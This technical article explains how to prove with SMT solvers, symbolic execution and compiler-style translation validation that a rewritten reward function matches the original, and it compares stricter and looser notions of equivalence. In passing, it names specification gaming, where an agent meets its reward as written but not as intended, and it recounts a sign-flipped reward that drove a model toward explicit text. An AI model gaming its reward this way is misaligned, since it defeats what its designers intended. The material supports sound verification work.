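# Proving that a rewritten reward function is equivalent to the original, with SMT solvers and symbolic execution

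## Reward functions, rewrites and what a solver can prove

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. A reward function is the code that computes this number. Engineers rewrite this code to make it faster or easier to read, and such a rewrite should leave every reward unchanged. For many reward functions, it is possible either to prove that both versions return the same number on every input or to find an input on which they differ.

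Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes a loop in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives a representation of the environment's current state and chooses an action. One step later it receives a real-number reward and enters a new state. The record of a run from the first state to the last is a trajectory. Most reward functions score one step at a time. O'Reilly's *Rewards*, a textbook chapter, defines a reward as a scalar (a single number) for the transition from a state through an action to the next state. Other reward functions return one number for a whole trajectory or, where the agent is a language model, a whole answer. Here, a reward function is code that maps a state, action and next state, or a trajectory or answer, to a number that training maximises.

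A constraint function is code that reports whether a step or trajectory is permitted, or by how much it violates a limit. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward subject to such limits. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses this method against specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies its reward function as written but not as the designer intended. A simple constraint function for a vehicle might return True when `speed <= 10`. If someone rewrites the test as `speed < 10`, the result changes only at a speed of 10, which a reviewer could easily overlook. Reward functions and constraint functions are both code that returns a value, so the same methods of comparison apply to both.

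### Who rewrites reward code, and what a slip can cost

Refactoring means restructuring code to improve its internal quality while preserving its behaviour. Engineers do it by hand, and coding models now do part of the work. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined 14,998 commits by coding agents in open-source Java projects and found that the agents explicitly set out to refactor in 26.1% of them. Those projects are general software, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents refactor reward functions. Language models also write reward code. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Eureka, a system in which a coding model drafts an executable reward function and then improves it by evolutionary search, guided by a text summary of the training statistics. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

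Much of this revision changes the reward on purpose. In one prompt, *RF-Agent* (2026) gives the model an existing reward function and instructs it to write a new one that differs in form and achieves a higher task score. Other requirements concern only how the code runs. *MLREF* (2026) instructs the model to write code that is compatible with TorchScript and uses torch tensors instead of numpy arrays. Porting a working reward function from numpy to torch is refactoring, because the goal is meant to stay the same. Equivalence is the right standard for such a port but not for a redesign, and a model in an automated pipeline may well port the code and retune the reward weights in the same pass. Below, "the original" means the reference version, and "the rewrite" means the refactored version.

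A mistake in such an edit is worse than most bugs because the reward function is the agent's only description of its task. Wrong reward code may not crash, so training continues and optimises whatever the code now rewards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a refactor that accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, a term that keeps the model's output close to natural language. The model therefore kept writing fluently while it pursued the lowest ratings it could get. Human raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to produce only that, even from innocuous prompts. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

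Two reward functions can return different rewards and still have the same optimal policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). If φ is any function that scores states, and γ is the discount that the agent applies to future reward, then adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues showed this in 1999, as *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* recounts. Looser standards of equivalence are therefore possible. The example that follows uses the strictest and simplest standard, identical outputs for all possible inputs, which is how *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) defines code equivalence.

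### A running example

Consider a vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting anything. After each step the reward function receives two integers, the distance to the target (`dist`) and the speed (`speed`), and a truth value for whether the vehicle hit something (`collided`). The original reads:

```python
def original(dist, speed, collided):
    r = 0
    if collided:
        r = r - 100
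    if dist == 0:
        r = r + 50
    else:
        r = r - dist
    if speed > 10:
        r = r - 2 * (speed - 10)
    return r
```

Someone tidies it. A collision looks like a special case, so the new version deals with it first and leaves at once:

```python
def faulty_rewrite(dist, speed, collided):
    if collided:
        return -100
    r = 50 if dist == 0 else -dist
    if speed > 10:
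        r = r - 2 * (speed - 10)
    return r
```

The early return is a common way to simplify nested code, and here it is wrong. In the original the collision penalty adds to the other terms; in the faulty rewrite it replaces them. A corrected rewrite keeps the tidier layout and restores the sum:

```python
def corrected_rewrite(dist, speed, collided):
    collision_term = -100 if collided else 0
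    distance_term = 50 if dist == 0 else -dist
    speed_term = -2 * (speed - 10) if speed > 10 else 0
    return collision_term + distance_term + speed_term
```

Suppose that the project's test suite consists of the first four rows of this table.

| dist | speed | collided | original | faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | False | 50 | 50 |
| 7 | 5 | False | −7 | −7 |
| 7 | 15 | False | −17 | −17 |
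| 0 | 12 | False | 46 | 46 |
| 0 | 0 | True | −50 | −100 |

The four tests cover cases with the vehicle at the target and away from it, and below and above the speed threshold. The faulty rewrite passes them all because none includes a collision. The fifth row does include one, and there the original returns −100 + 50 = −50, while the faulty rewrite returns −100. A test with a collision could still miss the fault, though only by bad luck. At `dist` = 0 and `speed` = 35, the bonus of 50 and the speeding penalty of 50 cancel, so both versions return −100.

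The difference is large enough to change what the agent learns. In the original, a collision always lowers the reward by 100 compared with the same step without one. Under the faulty rewrite, a slow-moving vehicle 120 units from its target gets −120 if it doesn't collide and −100 if it does, so at this distance the agent is rewarded more for colliding. The faulty rewrite also penalizes a high-speed crash no more than a low-speed one.

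Chip designers face the same weakness in testing. Synopsys, which sells design software, recommends proving that two versions of a circuit are equivalent because simulation is "only as complete as the test bench that drives it". In software, *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) measures how often six language models change a program's behaviour while refactoring it, and likewise concludes that predefined test suites are not enough.

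### What an SMT solver does

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true together. The formulas are satisfiable if such values exist, and a theory fixes what symbols like + and < mean, for example for whole numbers or for the fixed-width integers inside a processor. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) begins with a school puzzle in which Alice's age in 10 years is twice Bob's present age, and Bob's age in 22 years is twice Alice's present age. The user writes two equations, a + 10 = 2b and b + 22 = 2a, and the solver returns a = 18 and b = 14.

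Along with these values, the solver prints `sat`, short for satisfiable, which means that a solution exists. If there is no solution, it prints `unsat`. Barrett and colleagues illustrate `unsat` with the question of whether two 32-bit integers, the first of them even, can have the product 1 in processor arithmetic, where results that are too large wrap around. There are about 9 × 10¹⁸ such pairs, far more than any test suite could run through. The solver doesn't need to try each pair, because it works with the symbols x and y, as in algebra. It returns `unsat`, which is correct because an even number has no multiplicative inverse modulo a power of 2.

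Sometimes the solver returns `unknown`. SMT-LIB (2026), the standard for the solvers' common input language, defines this answer as an inconclusive search, with causes that include resource limits and the solver's own incompleteness. If the solver ran out of time or memory, a higher limit may produce `sat` or `unsat`. An `unknown` result is not evidence for or against equivalence, so a tool that reports it as "no difference found" misleads its user.

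### Proving equality by asking for a difference

A solver searches for one solution, whereas equivalence is a claim about all inputs, so the user has the solver search for a counterexample. To check whether a conclusion follows from some assumptions, the user asserts the assumptions and the negation of the conclusion. If the solver returns `unsat`, these cannot all be true together, so the conclusion follows from the assumptions. For example, Barrett and colleagues assert that all humans are mortal, that Socrates is human, and that Socrates is not mortal, and the solver returns `unsat`.

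To test whether two reward functions always return the same number, someone first translates both into formulas, and the solver then looks for an input on which the numbers differ. If the result is `sat`, the values that come with it are such an input, called a counterexample, and an engineer can run both functions on it to confirm the difference. If the result is `unsat`, no such input exists. The result is `sat` for the faulty rewrite, perhaps with the fifth row of the table as the counterexample, perhaps with another collision, and `unsat` for the corrected rewrite.

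The search may also include a precondition, a formula that limits the inputs for which someone claims equivalence. In the example, a natural precondition is that `dist` and `speed` are not negative, although the corrected rewrite agrees with the original even without it. Other rewrites need one. If the programmer replaced the test `dist == 0` with `dist <= 0`, the result would stay the same only if `dist` is never negative.

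Symbolic execution is one way to turn code with branches into the formulas a solver needs. It runs the code on symbols instead of values, so `dist` stands for every distance at once. At each `if`, the run splits and the tool records the condition for each branch. The conditions along a path combine into its path condition, the formula an input must satisfy to follow that path. The original function has three independent `if` statements, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. One of them has the path condition "`collided` is true, `dist` = 0 and `speed` ≤ 10", and every input that satisfies it gets a reward of −50. The faulty rewrite has only five paths because its early return skips the other branches. The path condition for that return is "`collided` is true", and the reward is −100. Comparing these two paths reveals many counterexamples at once, because every input that satisfies both conditions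 gets −50 from the original and −100 from the rewrite.

### How much an answer guarantees

A method for proving equivalence is sound if it never declares two versions equivalent when they differ, and complete if it can prove the equivalence of every pair that is equivalent. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) describes the guarantee of its checking method in terms of false negatives, which are bugs that a check misses. A method that is sound in this sense has none. A test suite is not sound, as the four passing tests show, although a failing test does establish a difference. A solver that returns `unsat` only when no solution exists, and `unknown` when it cannot decide, is sound but not complete. Its answer applies to the formulas, not the code. If the translation treats integers as unlimited while the program uses 32-bit integers that wrap around, the solver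 can correctly return `unsat` even though the two functions differ.

Program equivalence is undecidable, so no method can be sound and complete for all programs and also be certain to finish. *Faultless* (2026), a technique for comparing C functions, traces the difficulty to loops and recursion. The scope of an equivalence proof therefore matters. A proof of bounded equivalence covers only inputs or loop counts up to a stated limit, such as all trajectories of at most 50 steps. A proof of full equivalence covers every input of any length that satisfies the precondition. A bounded check amounts to a full proof if the tool also proves that no execution runs past the limit, as in *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*.

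The running example has no loops, and its arithmetic is limited to adding integers, comparing them and multiplying them by constants. Solvers can decide every question of that form, given enough time and memory, so `unsat` for the corrected rewrite means full equivalence. A function that adds up these rewards over a trajectory of any length needs a loop, so it falls outside that form.

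## The precedent in compilers: checking each translation

A compiler also rewrites code that has to keep its meaning. It translates a program from one language into another and usually rearranges it to make it faster. A bug in the compiler can make the translated program misbehave even if the original is correct. Researchers have tried to rule out such errors by proof since the 1960s, and many now do this by comparing two versions of a program, which is also how a rewritten reward function would be checked.

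### From proving the compiler to checking each run

The older approach is to prove once that a compiler translates every program correctly. CompCert, a C compiler, has such a proof. The guarantee is strong, but the proof takes a lot of work and covers only one compiler. In 1998, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman also pointed out in *Translation Validation* that even a minor change to the compiler means redoing the proof, which tends to freeze the compiler's design. They proposed leaving the compiler unproved and instead checking after each run that the output correctly implements the input, a method they named translation validation. When the check fails, it can produce a counterexample.

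Their validator took as input a program in Signal, a language for systems that react continuously to incoming signals, and the C code generated from it. In their example, the Signal program reads a number, outputs it, and counts down to 1 before it reads another. In C this becomes the body of an endless loop. The variables of the two programs don't match halfway through the loop body, so the proof compares them once per iteration, just after the C code has computed its output. The proof uses induction to cover runs of any length. It shows that the two programs start in corresponding states, and that every step of the C program corresponds to a step of the Signal program or to no step at all. One component, the analyzer, constructs the proof, and a much simpler one checks it, so users need to trust only the checker. *Translation Validation for Synchronous Languages*, by Pnueli, Shtrichman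 and Siegel, describes CVT, a fully automatic tool of this kind from the same European project.

Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the idea to GCC, a C compiler in everyday use. GCC optimizes a program in a series of passes, and Necula's validator compared the program's intermediate code before and after each pass. Two executions counted as equivalent if they made the same function calls and returned the same value, with the same memory contents at each call and at the return. Without help from the compiler, the validator matched up points in the two versions, inferred equations between their variables at those points, and tried to prove that the equations continued to hold.

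In Necula's example, the original loop recomputes g·i + 3 for each i. The optimized loop keeps the value in a register r and adds g on every iteration. The equation g·i + 3 = r links the two loops. If it holds at the start of an iteration, it also holds at the end, because g·(i + 1) + 3 = (g·i + 3) + g = r + g.

Necula ran the validator while GCC compiled its own source code (5,909 functions) and the Linux kernel (2,627 functions). On the GCC code, the validator failed to prove between 0.01% of conditions, for instruction scheduling, and 3.5%, for the pass that removes repeated calculations. Each failure is either a compiler bug or a false alarm, and a person has to find out which. Some optimizations led to false alarms in about 10% of functions. The validator also detected two bugs that Necula already knew of, but it raised three false alarms alongside one of them, in a program of only 100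 lines.

### How Alive2 compares two functions

Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) designed *Alive2* with avoiding false alarms as a main goal. The tool checks optimizations in LLVM, the framework behind compilers for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages. LLVM optimizes code from all of these languages after it has been translated into one intermediate language. Alive2 takes two functions in that language, the source (before an optimization) and the target (after it), and uses an SMT solver to look for an input on which the target does something the source does not allow. It unrolls loops a fixed number of times, so it can miss bugs that appear only after more iterations.

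Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, introduce the tool with a plain division and a guarded one. With the names changed, the pair looks like this:

```llvm
define i16 @source(i16 %x, i16 %y) {
  %q = sdiv i16 %x, %y
  ret i16 %q
}

define i16 @target(i16 %x, i16 %y) {
  %is_zero = icmp eq i16 %y, 0
  br i1 %is_zero, label %guard, label %divide
guard:
  ret i16 8888
divide:
  %q = sdiv i16 %x, %y
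  ret i16 %q
}
```

Both functions take two 16-bit integers, x and y. The source divides x by y. The target returns 8888 if y is zero and otherwise divides x by y.

In LLVM, division by zero has undefined behaviour, so the program may do anything afterwards. Compilers routinely rely on this, and a test for strict equality would reject many legitimate optimizations. Alive2 instead tests for refinement, a one-way relation in which the target may show only behaviours that the source allows. The source allows anything at y = 0, so the target may return 8888 there and still refine the source. The source does not refine the target, because its behaviour is undefined at y = 0, where the target returns a definite value.

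To check this, Alive2 translates each function into one formula for the return value and another for the inputs that trigger undefined behaviour. Branches become if-then-else expressions, so the tool doesn't need a separate formula for every path. If we ignore undefined arguments and the single quotient that overflows, the encoding amounts to this:

| | undefined behaviour | return value |
|---|---|---|
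| source | if y = 0 | x ÷ y |
| target | never | 8888 if y = 0, otherwise x ÷ y |

The solver then searches for an x and a y for which the source is defined and the target is undefined or returns a different value. The source is defined only when y is not zero, and then both functions return x ÷ y, so the solver returns `unsat`. If the source and target are swapped, it returns `sat`, and y = 0 is a counterexample for any x.

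LLVM also has two milder kinds of undefined behaviour. A *poison* value is the result of an invalid operation, such as an overflow in an addition marked as never overflowing. It spreads through later arithmetic but is harmless until the program depends on it, for instance in a branch. An *undef* value can be any value of its type, and can differ each time the program reads it. If x is undef, x + x can be odd, although 2x can't. Alive2 therefore stores a poison flag beside each value and creates a new solver variable each time the code reads an undef.

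Because of undef, one input can lead to many results. Refinement then requires that, for every input and every result the target can produce, the source can produce a result that is the same or less defined. Conditions of the form "for every … there is some …" are hard for solvers, and Z3, the solver Alive2 uses, could not decide a few function pairs for this reason.

Alive2 doesn't put all this into one large query. It runs a sequence of smaller checks, which are easier for the solver and lead to more precise error messages:

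1. The preconditions are not always false.
2. The target has undefined behaviour only where the source does.
3. The target returns on the same inputs as the source, except where the source has undefined behaviour.
4. The target returns poison only where the source does.
5. The target returns undef only where the source returns undef or poison.
6. Where the source returns an ordinary value, the target returns the same value.
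7. The target leaves memory in a state that refines the one the source leaves.

The first check guards against an empty proof. If no input satisfies the preconditions, the solver will never find a counterexample, however different the two functions are.

LLVM has many features that Alive2 does not support. When a function calls an unsupported built-in operation, Alive2 treats the call as an unknown function that may return any value and change anything in memory. This over-approximation includes behaviours that the real operation never has, and a counterexample might depend on one of them. Alive2 therefore tags every expression that comes from an approximated feature. When the solver finds a counterexample, it can leave out variables whose values make no difference. If no tagged expression appears in the counterexample, the bug is real. Otherwise, Alive2 reports no bug and lists the features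 that prevented a verdict.

### Compiler bugs and disagreements about meaning

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests, about 36,000 functions that exercise optimizations of the intermediate code. It detected 121 violations of refinement, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that are meant to fail under such a tool. The researchers reported 47 new bugs to the LLVM developers, and the two groups had fixed 28 of them by the time of publication.

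These tests revealed many bugs even though they rarely fail in normal use. Lopes and Regehr explain that the tests' own pass criteria are coarse. A test for an optimization that turns division by a power of two into a bit shift might only check that the output contains a shift instruction, whereas Alive2 compares the results for all inputs.

One of the bugs would be easy to make in reward code, where the result is usually a sum. LLVM regrouped a sum of four 8-bit numbers from ((a + b) + c) + d to (a + c) + (b + d), but still marked the additions as never overflowing. If the numbers are 100, −100, 100 and −100, the running totals in the original are 0, 100 and 0, so nothing overflows. After the regrouping, a + c is 200, which is too large for a signed 8-bit integer, so the result is poison.

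To estimate how much Alive2 misses, Lopes and colleagues randomly picked 36 LLVM bugs from other people's public reports. Alive2 caught 29. It missed five because its encoding assumes that function calls leave certain local variables unchanged, one because of an infinite loop, and one because the loop needs about 65,000 iterations to exit. The researchers also ran Alive2 while compiling five applications, including the SQLite database. Out of roughly 24,000 pairs of functions that an optimization had changed, it proved about 5,400 correct and found 84 violations. It ran out of time or memory on about 5,900, and more than half of all pairs contained something it did not support. During the project, the researchers also found six soundness bugs in the solver, Z3, that could invalidate a proof.

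Many of the findings arose because different parts of LLVM interpreted the same instruction differently. The `select` instruction, for example, picks one of two values, like Python's `a if c else b`. LLVM's reference manual was vague about what happens when one of the values is poison. Lopes and colleagues found that different parts of the compiler used several of the at least five possible readings, which led to wrongly compiled programs. They had to explain the options to the developers and reach agreement on one before anyone could fix the code. Over the project they wrote five patches to the reference manual and contributed to three more.

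In *Alive2 Part 2*, Lopes and Regehr give a simple case that was still open when they wrote. An optimization merges two nested tests, `if (x) { if (y) …`, into `if (x & y)`. The nested version reads y only when x is true, but the merged version always reads it, so a well-defined program becomes undefined if x is false and y is poison. Reward code has the same problem when someone ports nested `if` statements from plain Python to tensor operations, because the elementwise `&` evaluates both conditions for every entry, including entries for which the second condition makes no sense.

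### From compilers to reward code

The parts of translation validation have fairly direct counterparts in a check on reward code:

| Compiler | Reward code |
|---|---|
| translator: an optimization pass | an engineer or a coding model |
| source | the original |
| target | the rewrite |
| inputs on which the source is undefined | inputs outside the precondition |
| contents of memory | anything the function stores between steps |
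| counterexample | a state and action for which the rewards differ |

The first row has some support in the literature. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, treats a model that refactors code as a kind of translator. It recommends checking each translation and suggests SMT solvers or a validator such as Alive2 for demanding properties.

Most reward functions should be easier to check than LLVM code. Without undefined behaviour, as Lopes and colleagues note, refinement reduces to plain equivalence. If P is the precondition, the claim to prove is then

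for every x: if P(x), then original(x) = rewrite(x).

A function that always returns and never stores anything needs only the first and sixth of Alive2's checks. A function that stores something also needs a counterpart to the memory check. For example, a reward function might reward progress and save the current distance for the next step. Two versions could return the same reward now but save different distances, so their next rewards would differ.

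Refinement can be too weak a standard if the reward is random. Suppose the original adds −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. A rewrite that always adds 1 is a refinement, because the original could have produced every result the rewrite produces, but it raises the average reward by 1.

The comparison with compilers is weaker for Python. A proof about code relies on a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each construct does, but Python's reference manual describes the language only partially and in ordinary prose, according to *An Executable Structural Operational Formal Semantics for Python* (2021). The thesis proposes a formal semantics and derives an interpreter from it, so that people can test the definition against real programs. It also warns that proofs based on a semantics become questionable if the semantics differs from the actual implementation. For example, `-7 //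 2` is −4 in Python, while integer division of the same numbers in C gives −3, so a checker that used C's rule for Python code could approve a rewrite that changes the reward.

LLVM's manual is also in English, so the difference is one of degree. But Lopes and colleagues could write formal rules for a fairly small language and settle unclear points with its developers. Reward code also often calls numpy or torch, which a semantics for Python alone does not cover. The tagging method would still apply, since a checker could treat an unfamiliar library call as unknown and not report any difference that depends on it.

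The other weak point is the translator. Early validators depended on compiler passes making known kinds of changes. Pnueli and colleagues say there is no hope of an algorithm that finds the right correspondence between two arbitrary systems, and that theirs works because the code generator has a very specific structure. Necula likewise relied on each pass changing the program only in a limited way. A coding model isn't limited like this, since it can reorder terms, replace a data structure and restructure a loop in a single edit.

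This matters mainly when the code has loops, because a validator then has to find equations like g·i + 3 = r, which is hard if it can't infer what the translator did. For code without loops, the solver needs only the two functions, and Alive2's query doesn't use any information about how the optimizer produced the target. This therefore matters little for a reward function that scores one step without a loop. Even in the harder case, proofs are possible if both sides have a formal semantics. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) make no assumptions about the compiler and had language-model agents write machine-checked refinement proofs for 35 blockchain programs. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) reports similar machine-checked proofs for LLVM optimizations that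 Alive2 can't handle in practice.

Coding models also make more mistakes than a mature compiler. In the five applications, Alive2 found a violation in about 1.5% of the pairs it could decide. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* found changed behaviour in 19–22% of refactorings by three of its six models, although the prompts told the models to avoid unsafe rewriting. The two samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but a coding model's rewrites clearly need checking at least as much as a compiler's.

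*ACE* (2025) presents a tool that uses language models to refactor code and gives each result a confidence level, based partly on known failure patterns. The tool's developers did not try to prove equivalence in general, because it is undecidable by Rice's theorem. Proofs may still be possible for restricted code such as the running example.

### Formal verification of reward functions so far

No published work appears to apply translation validation to two versions of a reward function, so its use here is an inference from the compiler case. The closest precedent seems to be *MOVEMO* (2018), in which Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues verified reward functions for a simulated racing car. They modelled the reward as a set of state machines, one for each goal, such as staying in the middle of the road or keeping to a certain speed. They then used UPPAAL, a model checker (a program that explores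 all reachable states of a model), to test whether the reward always met a set of written requirements. One requirement was that on a straight road the speed reward must be negative whenever the car is more than 10 km/h below its target speed. The model had 6 state machines with 21 states in total, and its sensor readings took only a limited set of values, so the result holds only for those values. The checks helped them find and fix mistakes in their reward functions.

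This method checks one reward function against a list of requirements, but two functions can meet the same requirements and still differ. In the running example, a sensible requirement is that every collision gives a negative reward. If `dist` is never negative, the original meets it, since its reward after a collision is at most −50. The faulty rewrite also meets it, since it always returns −100.

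*MOVEMO* does contain a translation, however: once the model has passed its checks, a program converts it into a monitor that runs beside the agent and issues the rewards. Mallozzi and colleagues argue that the monitor meets the same requirements as the verified model because it behaves the same way. This argument depends on the conversion being correct. A validator could check each conversion, much as Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman checked C code against its Signal source.

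## Deciding what counts as the same reward

An engineer has to decide what "the same" means before writing a query, because a solver can prove only an explicitly stated claim. The running example used the strictest standard, identical outputs for all inputs. Looser standards accept more rewrites, but most of these standards depend on facts about the environment or the learning algorithm that the reward code doesn't contain.

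Write R₁ for the original, R₂ for the rewrite and x for an input, usually a transition from a state s through an action a to a next state s′. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its value. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards,

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

and J(π) is the expected return of an agent that follows the policy π. The main candidates, roughly from strongest to weakest, are:

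| Relation | Claim | What the rewrite may change |
|---|---|---|
| equal values | R₁(x) = R₂(x) for every x of the right types | no reward at all |
| equal values under a precondition P | R₁(x) = R₂(x) for every x with P(x) | rewards for inputs outside P |
| values within a tolerance ε | −ε ≤ R₁(x) − R₂(x) ≤ ε for every x with P(x) | any reward, by up to ε |
| equal returns | G₁ = G₂ for every trajectory the environment can produce | the step at which a reward arrives |
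| same optimal policies | the same policies maximise J₁ and J₂ | the scale of the reward, and anything else that leaves the best policies in place |

If two reward functions agree on every transition that can occur, their returns are equal, and if their returns are equal, they have the same optimal policies. Agreement within a tolerance doesn't quite fit this order. A small difference on each step guarantees neither equal returns nor the same optimal policies, and two functions with equal returns can differ by a large amount on a single step.

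### Equal values and preconditions

If two rewards count as the same only when they return equal values on every input, the solver searches for an input x with R₁(x) ≠ R₂(x), and `unsat` proves that none exists. This proof requires no knowledge of the environment or the training algorithm.

The drawback is that types usually allow more inputs than the environment produces. For example, the earlier rewrite tests `dist <= 0` instead of `dist == 0`. An integer can be negative, so the solver may return `dist` = −1 with no speeding and no collision. For this input, the original subtracts −1 and returns +1, while the rewrite returns 50. With the precondition `dist >= 0`, the solver returns `unsat`.

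The code that calls the reward function has to guarantee the precondition, because the function only receives `dist`. If the simulator computes `dist` as the absolute difference between two positions, the precondition follows from that line, and a solver can prove it in a separate query. If the simulator subtracts the vehicle's position from the target's, a vehicle that overshoots by one unit produces the counterexample above. (The original also behaves oddly there, since its reward grows as the vehicle overshoots further, but the two versions still disagree.) Where no proof is available, an assertion at the top of the function can stop the run when `dist` is negative, instead of letting it continue with a wrong reward. Leaving the precondition unwritten is the worst option, because the next person to replace the simulator won't know that the equivalence depended on it.

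*Client-Specific Equivalence Checking* (Mora, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a more general version of this idea. It treats two versions of a library function as equivalent for a client, a program that calls the function, if the client's outputs are the same with either version. In one example, the old function returns x, and the new one returns 9 when x is above 10 and x otherwise. The client calls the function only when x is at most 10, so the change never affects it. The condition on the client's branch serves as the precondition.

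In another example, the client does run the changed code but gives the same result. The old library returns x − 1 and the new one returns x. The client returns x if x is greater than the library's result and otherwise returns the library's result, so it returns x with either version.

Training code can absorb a change in this way. If the training loop clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, even the faulty rewrite with the early return is equivalent for this client, as long as `dist` is not negative. After a collision, both versions return −50 or less, which clipping turns into −1. Without a collision, they already agree. The proof would be correct, but it would no longer apply if someone removed the clipping.

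Mora and colleagues examined by hand 66 pairs, most of them in C, each consisting of a client and a library function that had changed. In 71% of the pairs, the change did not affect the client. In OpenSSL, a cryptography library, a key-checking function began to reject keys with missing parts. Of its 32 clients, 27 were unaffected, mostly because they created their keys with functions that fill in every part. By contrast, a fix for division by zero in a Linux function could affect 8 of 11 clients, because these passed on values from their own callers. A precondition can therefore depend on code several calls away.

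Their tool, CLEVER, extracts the precondition from the client automatically. It runs the client symbolically, replacing the library with an uninterpreted function (one for which the solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs). When a path reaches the library call, CLEVER compares the two library versions only under that path's condition. If none of these comparisons runs any changed code, the versions are equivalent for the client, and CLEVER can skip the slower query about their results. CLEVER handles only integers, and neither it nor any competing tool the researchers tried could solve three of its benchmarks, all with unbounded loops. The client of a reward function is often a physics simulator, which is probably too large for this method, so engineers will usually have to write the precondition themselves.

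### A tolerance on each step

Some rewrites change rewards slightly, either on purpose, for instance by replacing a slow formula with an approximation, or through rounding error. With a tolerance ε, the query still covers a single step, and the solver searches for an input that satisfies P and on which the rewards differ by more than ε.

Small gaps add up, however. If the two rewards never differ by more than ε, the returns of any trajectory differ by at most

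ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

The same bound holds for the expected return of every policy. Now let π₁ be optimal under the original and π₂ optimal under the rewrite. Then

J₁(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₂) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ J₂(π₁) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ J₁(π₁) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

The outer steps use the bound on returns, and the middle step holds because no policy beats π₂ under the rewrite. An agent that acts optimally under the rewrite therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in return under the original. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the returns differ by at most 1 and the loss is at most 2, which is 200 times the gap on one step.

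The loss can come close to that bound. Suppose an agent must choose once between two loops and stay in its choice forever. The original function gives a reward of 1.00 per step in loop A and 0.981 in loop B, while the rewrite gives 0.99 in A and 0.991 in B. The two functions differ by only 0.01 in each loop, but the rewrite makes B the better choice. An agent that therefore chooses B loses 0.019 of the original reward per step, or 1.9 in total.

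Whether a loss of 2 matters depends on the scale of the rewards. It is small beside the running example's collision penalty of 100. But if a task's only reward is a single 1 for success, the return can't exceed 1, so a bound of 2 on the loss guarantees nothing. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case in which multiplying R by a tiny positive number and by its negative produces two reward functions that are numerically close but rank all policies in opposite orders. A tolerance of 0.01 would accept a flipped sign on a reward of 0.005.

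Differences within the tolerance can also add up over successive rewrites. If each of ten rewrites stays within 0.01 of the one before, the last may differ from the original by as much as 0.1, so each new version needs to be compared with the original. Tolerances don't help with pass/fail rewards or constraint functions that return True or False, because when the only possible values are 0 and 1, any tolerance below 1 requires exact equality.

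### Equal returns

Some rewrites move a reward from one step to another without changing the discounted return. Suppose the original gives a reward of 1 when a robot picks up a parcel, and the rewrite gives the reward one step later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the later reward must be 1/0.99, about 1.0101, to keep the return the same.

A direct proof would have to compare sums over trajectories of every length, which needs a loop. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a way around this for environments with finitely many states and actions. They prove that two reward functions give equal returns on all trajectories from the environment's starting states exactly when, on every transition that can occur,

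R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ that is zero in every starting state. Φ is called a potential, and it must also be zero in terminal states, where an episode ends. An engineer who can write Φ down needs only a query about one step, plus a check of the starting and terminal states.

For the parcel, Φ is −1/0.99 in states where the robot has just picked it up and zero elsewhere. The condition on terminal states catches a likely mistake. If the episode ends with the pickup, the robot never receives its reward because there is no following step. The state after the pickup is then terminal but has a nonzero potential, so the check correctly fails.

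### The same optimal policies

If Φ need not be zero in the starting states, returns can change but, as mentioned earlier, optimal policies can't. This is the potential-shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, combine it with scaling and count two reward functions as equivalent if

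R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some constant λ > 0 and some bounded potential Φ. The proof is short. Over T steps, the shaping terms add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. As T grows, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. The second depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping shifts the returns of all policies from that state by the same amount. Multiplying by λ preserves their order.

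Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of added reward makes the agent prefer a worse policy for some environment and some original reward, so it isn't safe when nothing is known about the environment.

A small slip is enough to lose the guarantee. In the vehicle example, a natural potential is Φ = −`dist`, which rewards progress. With γ = 0.99, a move from distance 5 to distance 4 earns

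0.99 × (−4) − (−5) = 1.04.

Someone tidying this code might simplify the term to "old distance minus new distance", which is easier to read and gives 1. On this step the result differs from the original value by only 0.04, but the new term is no longer a shaping term.

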